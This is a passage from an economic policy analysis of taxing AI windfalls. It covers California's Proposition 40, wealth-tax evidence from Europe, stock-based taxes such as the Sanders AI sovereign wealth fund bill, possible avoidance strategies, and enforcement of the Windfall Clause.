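Proposition 40 valued private companies with a formula that Switzerland has used for decades: book value plus 7.5 times average yearly profit over three years. The formula can greatly overstate or understate a company's value. For example, an ordinary business with $10 billion of assets and a steady yearly profit of $1 billion is worth $10 billion to an investor who wants a 10% annual return, but the formula values it at $17.5 billion. The Hoover Institution's *Prop 40* and other critiques attacked the formula for overstating values like this.

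The formula would instead undervalue a fast-growing AI company. Suppose the example company were private, had no debt and had averaged $0.7 trillion of profit over three years, half of this year's figure. The formula gives 3 + 7.5 × 0.7 = $8.25 trillion, against a real value of $20 trillion, and a 2% tax on the founder's tenth would raise $16.5 billion. Either the owner or the state could replace the formula with an appraisal if they had clear and convincing evidence. Owners of overvalued businesses would have tried to do so, while owners of undervalued ones would have left the state to make the case.

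The measure's better protection was a rule that a company could not be valued for tax at less than investors had valued it in any funding round in the past two years. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) shows how much this matters for AI. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. But a company that earns plenty of cash, like the example company, can go two years without selling any shares, and the rule would then set no minimum.

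#### Founders' votes

Many founders hold special shares with extra votes, but Proposition 40 presumed that an owner's share of a private company was at least as large as her share of the votes. If that rule had applied to the example founder and she had half the votes, she would have owed 5% of $10 trillion, or $500 billion, on shares worth $2 trillion.

Galle, Gamage and colleagues, some of whom helped draft the measure, said in *Expert Report on the California 2026 Billionaire Tax* that this could not happen to the founder of a listed company. They said the rule was aimed at family businesses that use trusts to separate votes from ownership, and that anyone who disliked the result could submit an appraisal. Walczak replied in *Yes, the California Wealth Tax Could Tax Voting Interests* that the special shares do not trade on any exchange, even when the company's ordinary shares do, so the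 text seemed to cover them. An appraiser who got the value wrong could also face a penalty. The Tax Foundation calculated that the founder of the delivery company DoorDash could face a tax bill equal to 173% of the value of his shares, but said he would almost certainly get it overturned.

Officials would probably have adopted the drafters' reading. But a legislature could have fixed the wording quickly, whereas voters could only accept or reject a ballot measure as written.

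#### How many AI fortunes have a market price

Using the *Forbes* list, Boll and colleagues find that technology made up 73% of Californian billionaires' wealth at the end of 2025 and that four-fifths of it was in listed shares. Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang together held 41% of the state's billionaire wealth in July 2026, almost entirely in Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia.

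The newest fortunes are often in private companies, whose shares have no daily price. Across all industries, the proportion of billionaire wealth in listed companies fell from 65% to 60% in the first half of 2026, perhaps because private AI companies were growing faster. Anthropic has since filed for a stock-market listing, which would give its founders' shares a daily price.

If the remaining 40% of wealth were all private and all undervalued by 30%, as in Norway, the tax would lose 12% of its revenue. That is tolerable for a windfall plan, but the drafters allowed only 10% for all avoidance, including people moving away.

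### The fight over revenue

Galle and colleagues multiplied $2.18 trillion of billionaire wealth by 5%, subtracted the 10% and rounded the result to $100 billion. Liberty Lens' *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, by economists at the Hoover Institution, a right-leaning research centre at Stanford, put the figure at $40 billion.

| Estimate | Revenue, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Drafters | 100 |
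| Boll and colleagues, July 2026 wealth | 104 |
| The same, adding smaller billionaires whom *Forbes* misses | 128 |
| The same as the July estimate, but Page and three others left in time | 89 |
| Liberty Lens, after removing six people who announced they had left | 67.5 |
| Liberty Lens, allowing for further departures | 40 |

Neither team was neutral, because Saez advised the drafters and the Hoover economists campaigned in print against the measure. The official analysis, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026), estimates only that the tax would probably raise tens of billions of dollars.

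Much of the gap comes from disagreement over where a few people live. The Hoover Institution counted six billionaires, worth $536 billion together, as having left before January 1, including Page and Brin. Boll and colleagues doubt that most of these moves count, because California looks at where a person really lives and works. Brin, for example, was still spending half his time in the state and working at Alphabet. They think Page is the only one of the four richest who could plausibly claim to have left in time. His departure accounts for most of the drop from $104 billion to $89 billion.

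The teams disagree even more about lost income tax. Liberty Lens subtracts the income tax that departing billionaires would have paid from the wealth tax revenue, assumes the loss is permanent, and concludes that California would end up about $25 billion worse off. Boll and colleagues calculate that this method, with a discount rate of 1.5%, counts a loss of $1 billion a year as $67 billion in total. The same yearly loss adds up to only $5 billion if billionaires stop worrying after five years and come back, or if new ones replace them. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated the loss at under $1 billion a year and did not say how long it would last.

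So the answer depends on whether people would believe that the tax was a one-off. Liberty Lens argued that it would lead to more such taxes, though the text lifted California's constitutional limit on them only for this one. The Hoover Institution had better evidence in the state's "temporary" income tax surcharge of 2012. Voters had already extended it once, and they extended it indefinitely on the day they decided on Proposition 40.

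### The vote

Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2%. Hwang (2026) reports in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. The opponents' $378 million was about 0.4% of the $100 billion the tax was supposed to raise, so the campaign was cheap for the people who would have paid the tax.

Billionaires also paid for a counter-measure, Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on personal property such as business holdings, intellectual property and financial assets. Its campaign presented it as protection for pensions and savings (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*), and Governor Gavin Newsom endorsed it. It led by 2.6 points with about 96% of votes counted, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes*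 (2026). Only another ballot measure can repeal it, and the health-care union behind Proposition 40 says it will try again in 2028.

The result does not show that voters oppose taxing the rich. According to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), voters in Washington State upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million the same month, and Colorado adopted higher rates on large incomes. But those taxes are a poor substitute for a wealth tax in a windfall plan, because the example founder has no income to report. Proposition 42 binds only California, so Congress could still pass a federal wealth tax.

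### Who leaves, and whose wealth shrinks on paper

Studies that separate moving away from other responses to wealth taxes usually find that the other responses cost more, although opponents of these taxes mostly warn that the rich will leave.

*Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2025) compares people who paid Sweden's wealth tax before its abolition in 2007 with slightly less wealthy people who did not. After the repeal, the former payers became 30% less likely to emigrate. Few had been leaving before, so the effect on the number of wealthy taxpayers was modest. Raising the wealth tax by one percentage point reduces that number by about 2% in the long run. Danish reforms gave similar results.

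They also estimate that, of each extra dollar a higher wealth tax should raise, 22 cents is lost to emigration and another 54 cents to lower saving, avoidance and evasion. If the two losses can be added together, the government keeps about a quarter, which would fail the test for a windfall plan. But some of the 54 cents comes from people saving less, which matters little when the fortune already exists.

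In Switzerland, each canton sets its own wealth tax rate. Marius Brülhart and three co-authors found in 2022 that raising the rate by one percentage point cut reported wealth by about 43%. They compared two cantons that had changed their rates differently, and attributed about a quarter of the effect to people moving and a fifth to house prices. Changes in saving could explain little of the rest, so they suspected evasion. Swiss banks do not report customers' holdings to the tax office, which makes it easy to leave assets off a tax return.

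The clearest evidence of hidden wealth comes from Colombia. Juliana Londoño-Vélez and Javier Ávila-Mahecha used leaked records of offshore companies and a government amnesty to study the richest 0.01% of Colombians. About two-fifths had hidden wealth abroad, on average around a third of what they owned. Better information helps against this kind of evasion. Since 2010, US law has required foreign banks to report Americans' accounts. A 10% stake in a well-known company is also hard to hide.

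Other owners moved assets into a category the law did not tax. Sweden exempted stakes of more than 25% in private companies and all shares on a junior list of the Stockholm exchange, so whether a founder paid could depend on which list the company chose. The exemption also gave owners a reason to keep personal savings inside the business. Officials responded by taxing a company's spare cash as the owner's own once it passed a set limit.

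By 2025, nine of the twelve European countries that had wealth taxes in 1990 had repealed them. The Hoover Institution attributes the repeals to the cost of valuing assets, to avoidance and to people leaving. Galle and colleagues blame the exemptions, and the Swedish rules give some support to this view. A tax that exempts owners' stakes in their own companies would miss nearly all of an AI windfall.

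#### Norway's departures

The strongest recent evidence for the opponents comes from Norway. In 2022 a new government raised the top wealth tax rate from 0.85% to 1.1% and raised the tax on dividends. Blandhol compared households worth over 100 million kroner, about $10 million, with households worth 15 to 25 million, whose average wealth tax rate hardly changed. The share of the richer group leaving each year rose from 0.2% to more than 2%, while the other group's share barely changed. Those who left were about twice as rich as those who stayed.

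The people who left had paid about 2.3% of all wealth tax revenue the year before. The rate increase brought in far more than that, at least at first, and the newspaper Ara reports that revenue grew strongly after the reform. But in Blandhol's long-run model, wealth tax revenue eventually falls by more than 80%, mostly because business owners leave. That forecast extrapolates from a single year in which two taxes rose at once, and some of the people who left that year may only have brought forward a move they were already planning. Still, if 2% of the group left every year, a third would be gone after twenty years.

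Sales at firms whose owners had left fell by 12.6% compared with firms whose owners stayed. In Sweden, Jakobsen and colleagues found that employment in departing owners' businesses fell by a third, mostly because some firms closed. Other firms acquired 45% of those that closed, and the loss to the whole economy was very small.

### Leaving a state and leaving a country

Rich Californians can respond to a state wealth tax by moving to Nevada. Boll and colleagues calculate how high a permanent state wealth tax could go before departures made further increases lose revenue. If each percentage point of tax drives away e% of the wealth, a small increase in the rate t raises revenue in proportion to 1 − et, so revenue peaks at t = 1/e. Swiss and Spanish studies estimate e at about 10, which puts the peak at a rate of 10%. A yearly tax also shrinks the fortunes it taxes, and accounting for that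 lowers the revenue-maximizing rate to 3.8%.

These averages are an unreliable guide to a windfall. They come from millionaires, and someone who wouldn't move to save $20,000 a year might move to save $40 billion. In Spain, some of the recorded moves to Madrid, which charged no wealth tax, were people claiming a second home as their main one. When a few people own most of the wealth, a single move can also remove a large part of the tax base. The example founder has nearly as much wealth as all of California's billionaires combined, and the state would lose all of her tax if she left.

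Proposition 40 dealt with this by setting the residence date in the past, but a government can do that only once. After that, billionaires would watch for the next measure and leave early.

A federal tax would be much harder to escape by moving. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and anyone with a large fortune who gives up citizenship owes an exit tax, which is income tax on all her unsold gains as if she had sold everything the day before. The founder's exit tax would be about $476 billion, roughly twelve years of a 2% wealth tax. She might still pay it and leave if she expected her shares to keep rising, but the Treasury would have collected its money early.

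Most countries stop taxing people who move away, though some continue for a while. Norway normally treats people who leave as residents for three more years, but under its treaty with Switzerland, those who move there stop being treated as residents from the first day. This helps explain why many choose Switzerland. Norway has since tightened its exit tax, so people who leave with large unsold gains must pay within twelve years. In Blandhol's model, an exit tax of only 1% of the value of an owner's company keeps more of the productive owners in the country, and the wealth tax reform then slightly raises national output instead of lowering it.

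### The 2% minimum

In 2024, the economist Gabriel Zucman proposed to the G20 group of large economies that countries worldwide make their billionaires pay at least 2% of their wealth a year in personal taxes. Someone who already paid that much in income tax would owe nothing more. He estimated that this would raise $200 billion to $250 billion a year from about 3,000 people.

The founder pays no personal income tax, so she would owe $40 billion under either the minimum or a plain 2% wealth tax. To pay the plain tax, she would have to sell $52.5 billion of shares, because the sale itself would incur $12.5 billion of income tax. Under the minimum, income tax on the sale counts towards the $40 billion, so she would have to sell only $40 billion of shares. The plain tax would therefore bring the Treasury more money.

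France has come closest to adopting the idea. In February 2025 the National Assembly passed a 2% minimum tax on fortunes above €100 million, by 116 votes to 39. People who left the country would have remained subject to the tax for five years. The Senate rejected the bill that June by 188 to 129, and in October the Assembly voted down a similar proposal by 228 to 172.

In the French debate, Arthur Mensch, who runs the AI company Mistral, objected that he could not pay such a tax. He had become a billionaire on paper through shares in a private company that was not yet making a profit. Zucman answered that founders in Mensch's position could hand over shares instead.

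## Collecting in shares instead of cash

Zucman replied to Mensch that a founder without cash could pay in shares. A company can pay this way too. Under a stock tax, it issues new shares to the government, so it spends no money and no owner has to sell.

Suppose the example company has 100 billion shares at $200 each and a law entitles a public fund to 10% of it. The company issues 11.1 billion new shares to the fund. The company is still worth $20 trillion, but it now has more shares, so the price of each falls to $180. The fund holds $2 trillion, and every other owner's shares are worth 10% less, with the founder's holding falling from $2 trillion to $1.8 trillion.

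Collecting shares doesn't require calculating a profit, so write-offs, research spending and old losses make no difference. It doesn't require valuing the company either, because a tenth of the shares is worth a tenth of whatever the company turns out to be worth. The company can still license its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, but the fund owns part of that subsidiary through its shares in the parent. If the fund held half the company, half of the $64 billion that profit shifting can save in tax would belong to the fund.

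Collecting in new shares also takes value from foreign and tax-exempt owners, whom a tax on shareholders' gains would miss. *Sharing the Algorithm*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, gives the example of a Saudi state fund that invests in an American AI company. The United States cannot charge that fund a wealth tax, but it can dilute the fund's shares. New shares would dilute pension funds' holdings too, so future pensioners would bear part of the cost.

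### From 0.2% a year to 50% at once

Altman (2021), who runs OpenAI, proposed that companies above a certain value pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares to an American Equity Fund. The fund would also receive a 2.5% tax on private land, paid in dollars. Every adult citizen would receive a yearly payment in cash and shares, which he estimated at $13,500 after ten years. Private companies with revenue above $1 billion could let the tax build up until they listed on the stock market, or eventually pay in cash. The full rate would apply only once the economy had grown by 50%.

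In GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), a seminar transcript, Altman said that a wealth tax on people would be too hard to run, whereas companies have a share price. William Gale, a tax economist at Brookings, liked the idea of taxing companies instead but expected people to move their money into things the tax left out, such as art and yachts. That matters less for a windfall, because if a founder sells her shares to buy a yacht, somebody else owns them and the company still pays.

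*A Wealth Tax on Corporations' Stock* (Saez and Zucman, 2021) proposed a yearly tax of 0.2% on the stock of listed companies, and of private companies worth more than $1 billion, across the G20 countries. A company could pay in cash or in shares, which the government would sell. The example company would owe $40 billion, as much as a 2% wealth tax would collect from its founder alone, but other shareholders would bear nine-tenths of the stock tax.

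The choice between cash and shares lets private companies exploit valuation errors. If officials value a company at half its true worth, it pays in cash and halves its tax. If they overvalue the company, it pays in shares. Making every private company pay in shares would remove this advantage.

A yearly tax also lowers share prices as soon as investors expect it. If they discount future income at a rate r, a tax at rate t cuts the price by t/(r + t). At a 4% discount rate, Saez and Zucman's tax would cut prices by about 5%, and Altman's would cut them by 38%, more than the 15% he assumed. Even at a 10% discount rate, Altman's would cut them by 20%. The example company would then pay $308 billion to $400 billion a year instead of $500 billion. The plan would survive, but today's owners would bear the whole loss at once.

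Law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz would tax only AI companies and only once, because a yearly tax would eventually give the government control of them. They leave the rate open but want it low enough that the government doesn't get a controlling stake. The Treasury would define an AI company and update the definition as companies found ways around it. Officials could use what a company tells investors, customers and journalists as evidence that it sells AI.

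AI companies have made vaguer proposals. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* describes OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out together how to fund it. Anthropic has suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Neither idea can be tested for avoidance until someone specifies who has to pay.

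| Design | Payment by the example company this year, $ trillion | Share of the company handed over after ten years | Founder's 10% stake after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saez and Zucman, 0.2% a year | 0.04 | 2% | 9.8% |
| Altman, 2.5% a year | 0.5 | 22% | 7.8% |
| Sanders, 50% once | 10 | 50% | 5% |

The payments in the table are at this year's share price. Altman's tax would take about 27 years to hand over half the company.

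### The Sanders bill

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill of June 2026, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, covers any company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. The tax would start 90 days after the bill became law. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, though the general idea has support in both parties.

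The bill requires a company to issue new shares, though people often describe it as taking half of the existing ones. The Treasury must hold 50% of all shares immediately after the payment, so a company with 100 shares has to issue another 100, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* also points out. The example company's share count would double, and its share price would halve to $100. If the bill required only new shares equal to half the old number, the fund would own a third of the company, worth $6.7 trillion instead of $10 trillion.

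The drafters expected companies to resist, and wrote several rules against avoidance:

- **Classes of shares.** The fund receives half of every class, including those with extra votes.
- **Later issues.** Whenever the company issues more shares, even as staff pay, it owes the fund the same number.
- **Buybacks.** Buying back shares does not reduce the number it owes.
- **Related companies.** Companies under common control add their AI sales together for the $200 million test.
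- **Buyers' reports.** Businesses that buy more than about $25 million of AI products a year must tell the tax authority who sold them.
- **Underpayment.** A company that pays too little owes enough shares to bring the fund's stake to 60%, or 150 new shares for every 100 old ones.
- **Moving abroad.** A company that puts itself under a foreign parent still counts as American if its old shareholders own more than half of that parent. It also counts if its managers remain mainly in the United States and it keeps at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income there.
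- **Separation.** A company with other businesses must split off its AI business within 90 days, and only the AI business pays.

### What a tax adviser would try

An adviser would start before the tax date, while the company can still change what its shares are worth. If the example company did nothing, the fund would receive $10 trillion.

| Move before the tax date | Fund receives, $ trillion | Does the bill stop it? |
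|---|---|---|
| Give the old owners preferred shares with first claim on $15 trillion | 2.5, if the fund gets only ordinary shares | Yes |
| Borrow $4 trillion and pay it to the old owners | 8 | No |
| Give the old owners notes that pay 40% of all future profit | 6 | Not clearly |
| Split the company and put $12 trillion of its value in the non-AI part | 4 | Not clearly |

Preferred shares are paid before ordinary ones, so a fund that holds half of the ordinary shares and no preferred shares could receive very little. Giving the fund half of every class solves this, but it doesn't fully protect the fund's votes. A company's charter can give ten votes to a share that the same person has held for several years and one vote to a new share of the same class. If all the other shares carried ten votes, the fund would have half the shares but about 9% of the votes. The drafters could prevent this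 by giving the fund's shares the best rights that anyone else's shares carry.

The loan works because the tax applies to shares, and every dollar that leaves the company beforehand makes the shares worth less. Each dollar paid out saves the old owners 50 cents of dilution, so even an owner who pays the top 23.8% tax on the dividend comes out ahead. Lenders would limit the damage, since the plan would fail only if the company paid out more than $10 trillion. A better law would count large payouts made after the bill was introduced, as Proposition 40 did with gifts.

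Notes that pay a share of profit are effectively shares, but the bill counts only stock and partnership interests. Courts sometimes treat a loan as stock when the lender's return depends on profit and the company never has to repay a fixed sum. The Treasury would probably make that argument and spend years litigating it.

#### Splitting the company

The separation rule does more harm to the plan than any of these, because it brings back transfer pricing. After the split, the same people own both companies, but the fund owns half of the AI company and none of the other. The owners therefore want the non-AI company to get the customers, the patents on AI-designed drugs and a long, cheap licence to the model. The bill bans shared directors, loans and joint ventures between the two, but not supply contracts. Officials would have to decide what the licence is worth, a question that took fifteen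 years in Facebook's case.

Companies would have 90 days to separate. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, took two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982. The drafting is also flawed, because if a company misses the deadline, the tax falls on the "separated entity", which does not yet exist.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz considered a similar design, in which each company moves its AI into a new entity and gives the government a share of it. They warned that companies could manipulate the entity's value because no outside investor would hold the same shares and watch for abuse. Shares in the whole parent avoid this problem, though they also give the public a stake in businesses unrelated to AI. For a windfall plan, that is a good tradeoff. A 25% stake in the whole example company is worth $5 trillion. If the owners had stripped its AI business down to $8 trillion, the government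 would need more than half of that business to hold the same value.

#### Staying small and moving abroad

The example company could not get under the $200 million threshold without splitting into 20,000 unrelated companies. The threshold matters much more to a start-up. If one is worth $5 billion and has $199 million of AI sales, another $2 million of sales would cost its owners $2.5 billion. They might instead sell the company for cash to a large AI company that has already paid the tax. No new shares are due on a cash purchase, so the law would encourage the concentration it is meant to counter. Raising the stake gradually, from zero at $200 million of sales to the full rate at several billion dollars, would reduce this incentive.

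The rules on moving abroad are hard for a very large company to avoid. A merger with a foreign company escapes them only if the old shareholders end up with half or less of the combined company, and no foreign company is worth the $20 trillion this would take. But the rules exempt a company with substantial business in its new home country, which under the regulations the bill relies on means about a quarter of its staff, pay, assets and income. To qualify, the example company would have to put roughly $750 billion of its $3 trillion of capital in one country. That would be much cheaper than handing over $10 trillion of shares, but it would take years, so the exception mainly helps companies that start before the bill passes.

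A new laboratory could set up abroad. Read literally, the bill covers a French company, because its definition names no country, but the Treasury cannot make a French company issue shares. Saez and Zucman would instead tax a foreign company according to where it sells. If the example company were based abroad and made half its sales in the United States, it would owe half the tax, in cash. Altman also suggested a test based on American revenue.

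### Getting money out of the fund

The company can still keep cash from the fund after handing over its shares. According to the bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the fund would pay out 5% of its value a year. If it held $10 trillion of the example company's shares, it would pay out $500 billion a year on them.

The company doesn't have that much to pay out. After running costs, new data centres and federal tax, it has $632 billion left. The fund would get half of that, $316 billion, if the company paid it all out as dividends, and nothing if the company spent it on more data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic pay no dividends, and Alphabet and Meta started paying them only in 2024, at well under 1% of their value a year.

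Companies can also return cash by buying back shares. If the example company spends $400 billion this way and the fund doesn't sell, the other owners get all the cash. The fund's stake rises from 50% to 51%, so the fund loses no value, but it gets no cash to send to households. The fund would also gain a majority of the votes, which might make a founder prefer not to return cash at all.

The fund owns half of whatever the company builds, so the money is not lost as it would be with an unpaid levy. The fund could sell 5% of its shares each year, as an ordinary investor would, but the bill bars payouts that require a sale, to preserve the fund's stake. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who also want the public to keep its votes, suggest borrowing against the shares. The founder does the same under "buy, borrow, die", except that the fund never dies and its loans would add to the federal debt.

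A windfall plan meant to replace lost wages should let the fund sell its shares. If the shares rise by more than 5% a year, the fund can sell 5% annually and still grow. The bill also authorises Congress to spend the 5% but doesn't require it to, so households would depend on a vote every year.

Companies could pay profit to insiders rather than to all shareholders. A $200 billion bonus to the founder would cost the fund about half that sum, less the tax the company saved. The best protection is that pension funds and other outside investors hold the same class of shares, so they would lose money too and can sue. That protection is weak in a private company where insiders own nearly all the other shares.

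### Earlier public stakes

Alaska has paid every resident a dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The Sanders bill lists payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Until 2016, a formula based on the fund's earnings mostly set the amount. That year the governor vetoed about half the dividend to help fill a budget gap, and the state's supreme court later ruled that the money needed the legislature's approval each year. The state has not spent the fund's capital, which is worth over $89 billion, but the payments have become a yearly political fight.

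Norway's fund is far larger and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. It invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10% of any company. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Sanders answers that AI companies trained their models on the public's writing and art, so the public has a similar claim. Even if Sanders is right, the two funds provide evidence about managing shares and paying dividends, but little about making companies hand shares over.

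Sweden came closer to doing that. In 1976 the trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that larger companies issue new shares worth 20% of their profits each year to union-run funds. The example company would have owed $280 billion of shares, or 1.4% of its value, and at that pace the funds would have owned half of it in about 49 years. Business owners campaigned against the plan, and tens of thousands of people marched in Stockholm in 1983. A law passed that year instead made companies pay cash, which five regional funds used to buy shares on the market. The scheme ended through repeal rather than avoidance, when a new government abolished the funds after winning the 1991 election, before they owned much.

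The US government already holds shares in private companies. In August 2025 it took almost 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly grants it had already promised the company, and accepted no board seat. American Action Forum counts direct stakes in more than a dozen companies under the Trump administration. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump has also proposed stakes in AI companies, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's savings accounts for children. Unlike with a stock tax, the government generally offered something in exchange for its stakes, such as money or approval of a merger.

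That difference could matter in court because the Constitution requires the government to pay fair value when it takes private property, but not when it taxes. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the hardest question is whether courts would see shares as interchangeable, like cash. Listed shares nearly are interchangeable, but no court has decided the question. If judges called the Sanders tax a taking, the government would owe the example company's owners about $10 trillion.

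### Investment, control and risk

A public stake may do little to discourage investment that a company funds from its own profits. If the example company spends $100 on a data centre instead of paying it out as dividends, the fund gives up $50 and later gets half the income. It therefore shares the cost and the return equally with the other owners, which has the same effect as a cash-flow tax.

The Sanders bill loses that advantage when a company raises new money. If the example company sells $100 billion of shares to new investors after the tax, it must also give the fund the same number of shares for free. The company is now worth $20.1 trillion. The fund holds half, or $10.05 trillion, the new investors hold $100 billion, and the old private owners hold $9.95 trillion, which is $50 billion less than before. A company in that position would borrow instead, or build less. The drafters could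 fix this by letting new shares dilute the fund's stake as they dilute other shareholders' stakes, or by making the fund pay for its new shares.

The problem is worse for early investors. If the fund takes half of the one laboratory in ten that succeeded, an investor who spread $1,000 across all ten gets back only $550. A yearly stock tax such as Altman's has a different drawback, because it takes 2.5% of the company's value whether the company earns a windfall or only a normal return. Altman thought a larger problem was that companies would pay money out to shareholders instead of reinvesting it, because whatever they kept would be taxed again the next year.

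Critics worry as much about control. Under the bill, the fund's directors must promote worker welfare, public safety, competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when these conflict with the company's profits, and nobody can sue them for doing so. If investors expect lower profits as a result, the company and the fund's half of it will both be worth less. Phillip Magness, an economist quoted by The Center Square, expects the tax to depress the valuations behind Sanders's $7 trillion estimate. Dilution alone divides the company's value without reducing it, but investors' fear of the new directors could lower it.

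The American Action Forum objects that one owner would have seats on the boards of every rival. The bill forbids the fund to coordinate the companies, but that would be hard to enforce when all the fund's directors have the same instructions. A fund that owns half of each competitor also earns more when none of them cuts prices.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told The Center Square that the government would have a conflict of interest when regulating the companies. The government already has some interest in their profits, since it collects 21 cents of tax on each dollar. If it also owned half the shares, it would have a claim on 60.5 cents. Schneier would rather tax the companies in cash and build a separate public AI system.

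The fund's independence also depends on who can appoint and remove its managers. The president would choose seven commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the two houses of Congress, with no more than four from one party. The president could remove them only for misconduct or poor performance, but the Supreme Court has repeatedly weakened such protections since 2020. A president who could dismiss commissioners at will would control half the votes at every large AI company.

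Non-voting shares would remove most of this danger and still give the public its half of the profits. The fund would then rely on other shareholders to demand dividends, which is reasonable at a listed company with many independent owners. A plan meant only to share a windfall doesn't need voting shares, but Sanders wants the votes as much as the money, because he wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

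Finally, the fund would lose value if share prices fell. If the example company fell back to $15 trillion, the fund's stake would drop by $2.5 trillion and its 5% payout by $125 billion a year. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, claims that AI companies would bear such losses and the government would not. The government would indeed lose no money that it had paid in, but its stake and the payout would still shrink. Spreading the fund across many industries would reduce this risk, but also the public's share of an AI windfall.

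### Owning shares before they are valuable

The case for acting early is partly political. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* argues that the Windfall Clause takes effect only after a company has become extraordinarily rich, when its owners may be powerful enough to overturn or ignore the promise. If people already own shares, they gain as the company grows, and opponents would have to take those shares away rather than just block a payment.

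Early stakes are also cheaper, because giving up a small share of a young laboratory costs its founders little on paper. A government can buy a stake without imposing a tax, so there would be no tax to avoid or to challenge as unconstitutional. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a 5% stake would cost about $48 billion. That price already reflects investors' hopes, so on average the government should expect only an ordinary return for the risk. But the shares would pay best if AI did most of the work and wages collapsed, which is when the public would need the money. If AI disappointed, the government would lose money, but people would still have jobs.

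Buying stakes would also be fair to early investors. If the government paid half the cost of all ten laboratories, it and the private investor would each put in $500 and get back $550.

Who holds the shares affects whether ownership stays broad. Altman would give citizens shares directly, partly because someone who owns a share of Amazon is pleased when Amazon does well. Gale thought people would be more likely to save shares than cash. But when Russia's government gave almost every citizen a voucher in 1992 to exchange for shares in state companies, many people who needed money sold theirs cheaply to the investors who ended up owning much of Russian industry. Altman would forbid people to sell or borrow against their future payments, but they could still sell the shares they had received, and a household that had just lost its wages would have good reason to do so.

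## Keeping the duty to pay in force

A household can lose its part of a windfall by selling its shares too early, or because the duty to pay ends before the money arrives. A company may renegotiate its pledge, a court may strike down a tax, or a later legislature may repeal it.

### Who could sue on a Windfall Clause

Courts often refuse to enforce a promise to make a gift, but O'Keefe and colleagues expect them to enforce the Windfall Clause. If the distributor takes on duties in return, such as publicising the company's gifts, the Clause is an ordinary contract. Even without such duties, American courts generally enforce promises to charities, though California and New York also require that someone has acted on the promise. Setting up a distributor would probably meet that requirement.

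Shareholders might sue to stop the payments. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, judge a board's decision by its value when the board made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the Clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, soon after investors valued the company at about $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax, but the grant was probably reasonable at the time.

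Shareholders would also have only about three years from the signing to sue. In one Delaware case, a company had signed a ten-year charter for ships in 1986, and a shareholder who sued in 1990 argued that each payment was a new wrong. The judge held that any wrong had happened when the company signed the contract.

These rules protect a board that wants to pay. A later board that wants to stop paying needs only the distributor's agreement, because the parties to a contract can change it whenever they both consent. If the company chooses the distributor's trustees, it would in effect be negotiating with itself. The public could do little about this, since usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the distributor's charter give outsiders, called "contract plaintiffs," the right to monitor its managers and sue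 them.

Even an independent distributor might settle for less than it is owed, so the plan could fail without a judge ruling against it. Suppose the example company refuses to pay its $50.8 billion and the distributor thinks it has a 40% chance of winning in court. Ignoring legal costs, the distributor should accept any offer above $20.3 billion.

### Suing a company richer than most states

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that it would be extremely hard to write a contract without loopholes that a company could use its windfall to find. If a company earned $11 trillion in a year and owed everything above $1 trillion, it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape that year's payment. Drafters with a budget of $10 million would have spent one dollar for every million at stake. Leike compared this with the "McLibel" case, in which McDonald's spent several million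 dollars suing two campaigners, who spent about £30,000 over ten years. McDonald's outspent the campaigners by less than 1,000 to one, and they still lost.

The comparison exaggerates the problem. Under the illustrative 2020 schedule, the company would owe about $2 trillion on those profits. The distributor's budget when the dispute begins matters more than what the drafters spent years earlier, and a distributor with a $2 trillion claim could borrow against it to pay lawyers. Each extra dollar spent on lawyers also probably helps less than the one before.

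Cullen O'Keefe replied that the contract could make the company pay the distributor's legal costs. It could also copy the conditions lenders impose on borrowers, such as rules about accounting and where the company may be based. He especially liked the idea of turning the claim into a security that investors could trade, which would make it easier to enforce. But if the distributor sold the whole claim early, the buyers would collect the windfall. In the 2020 example, the public would have received about $650 million for a claim that might pay $488 billion a year.

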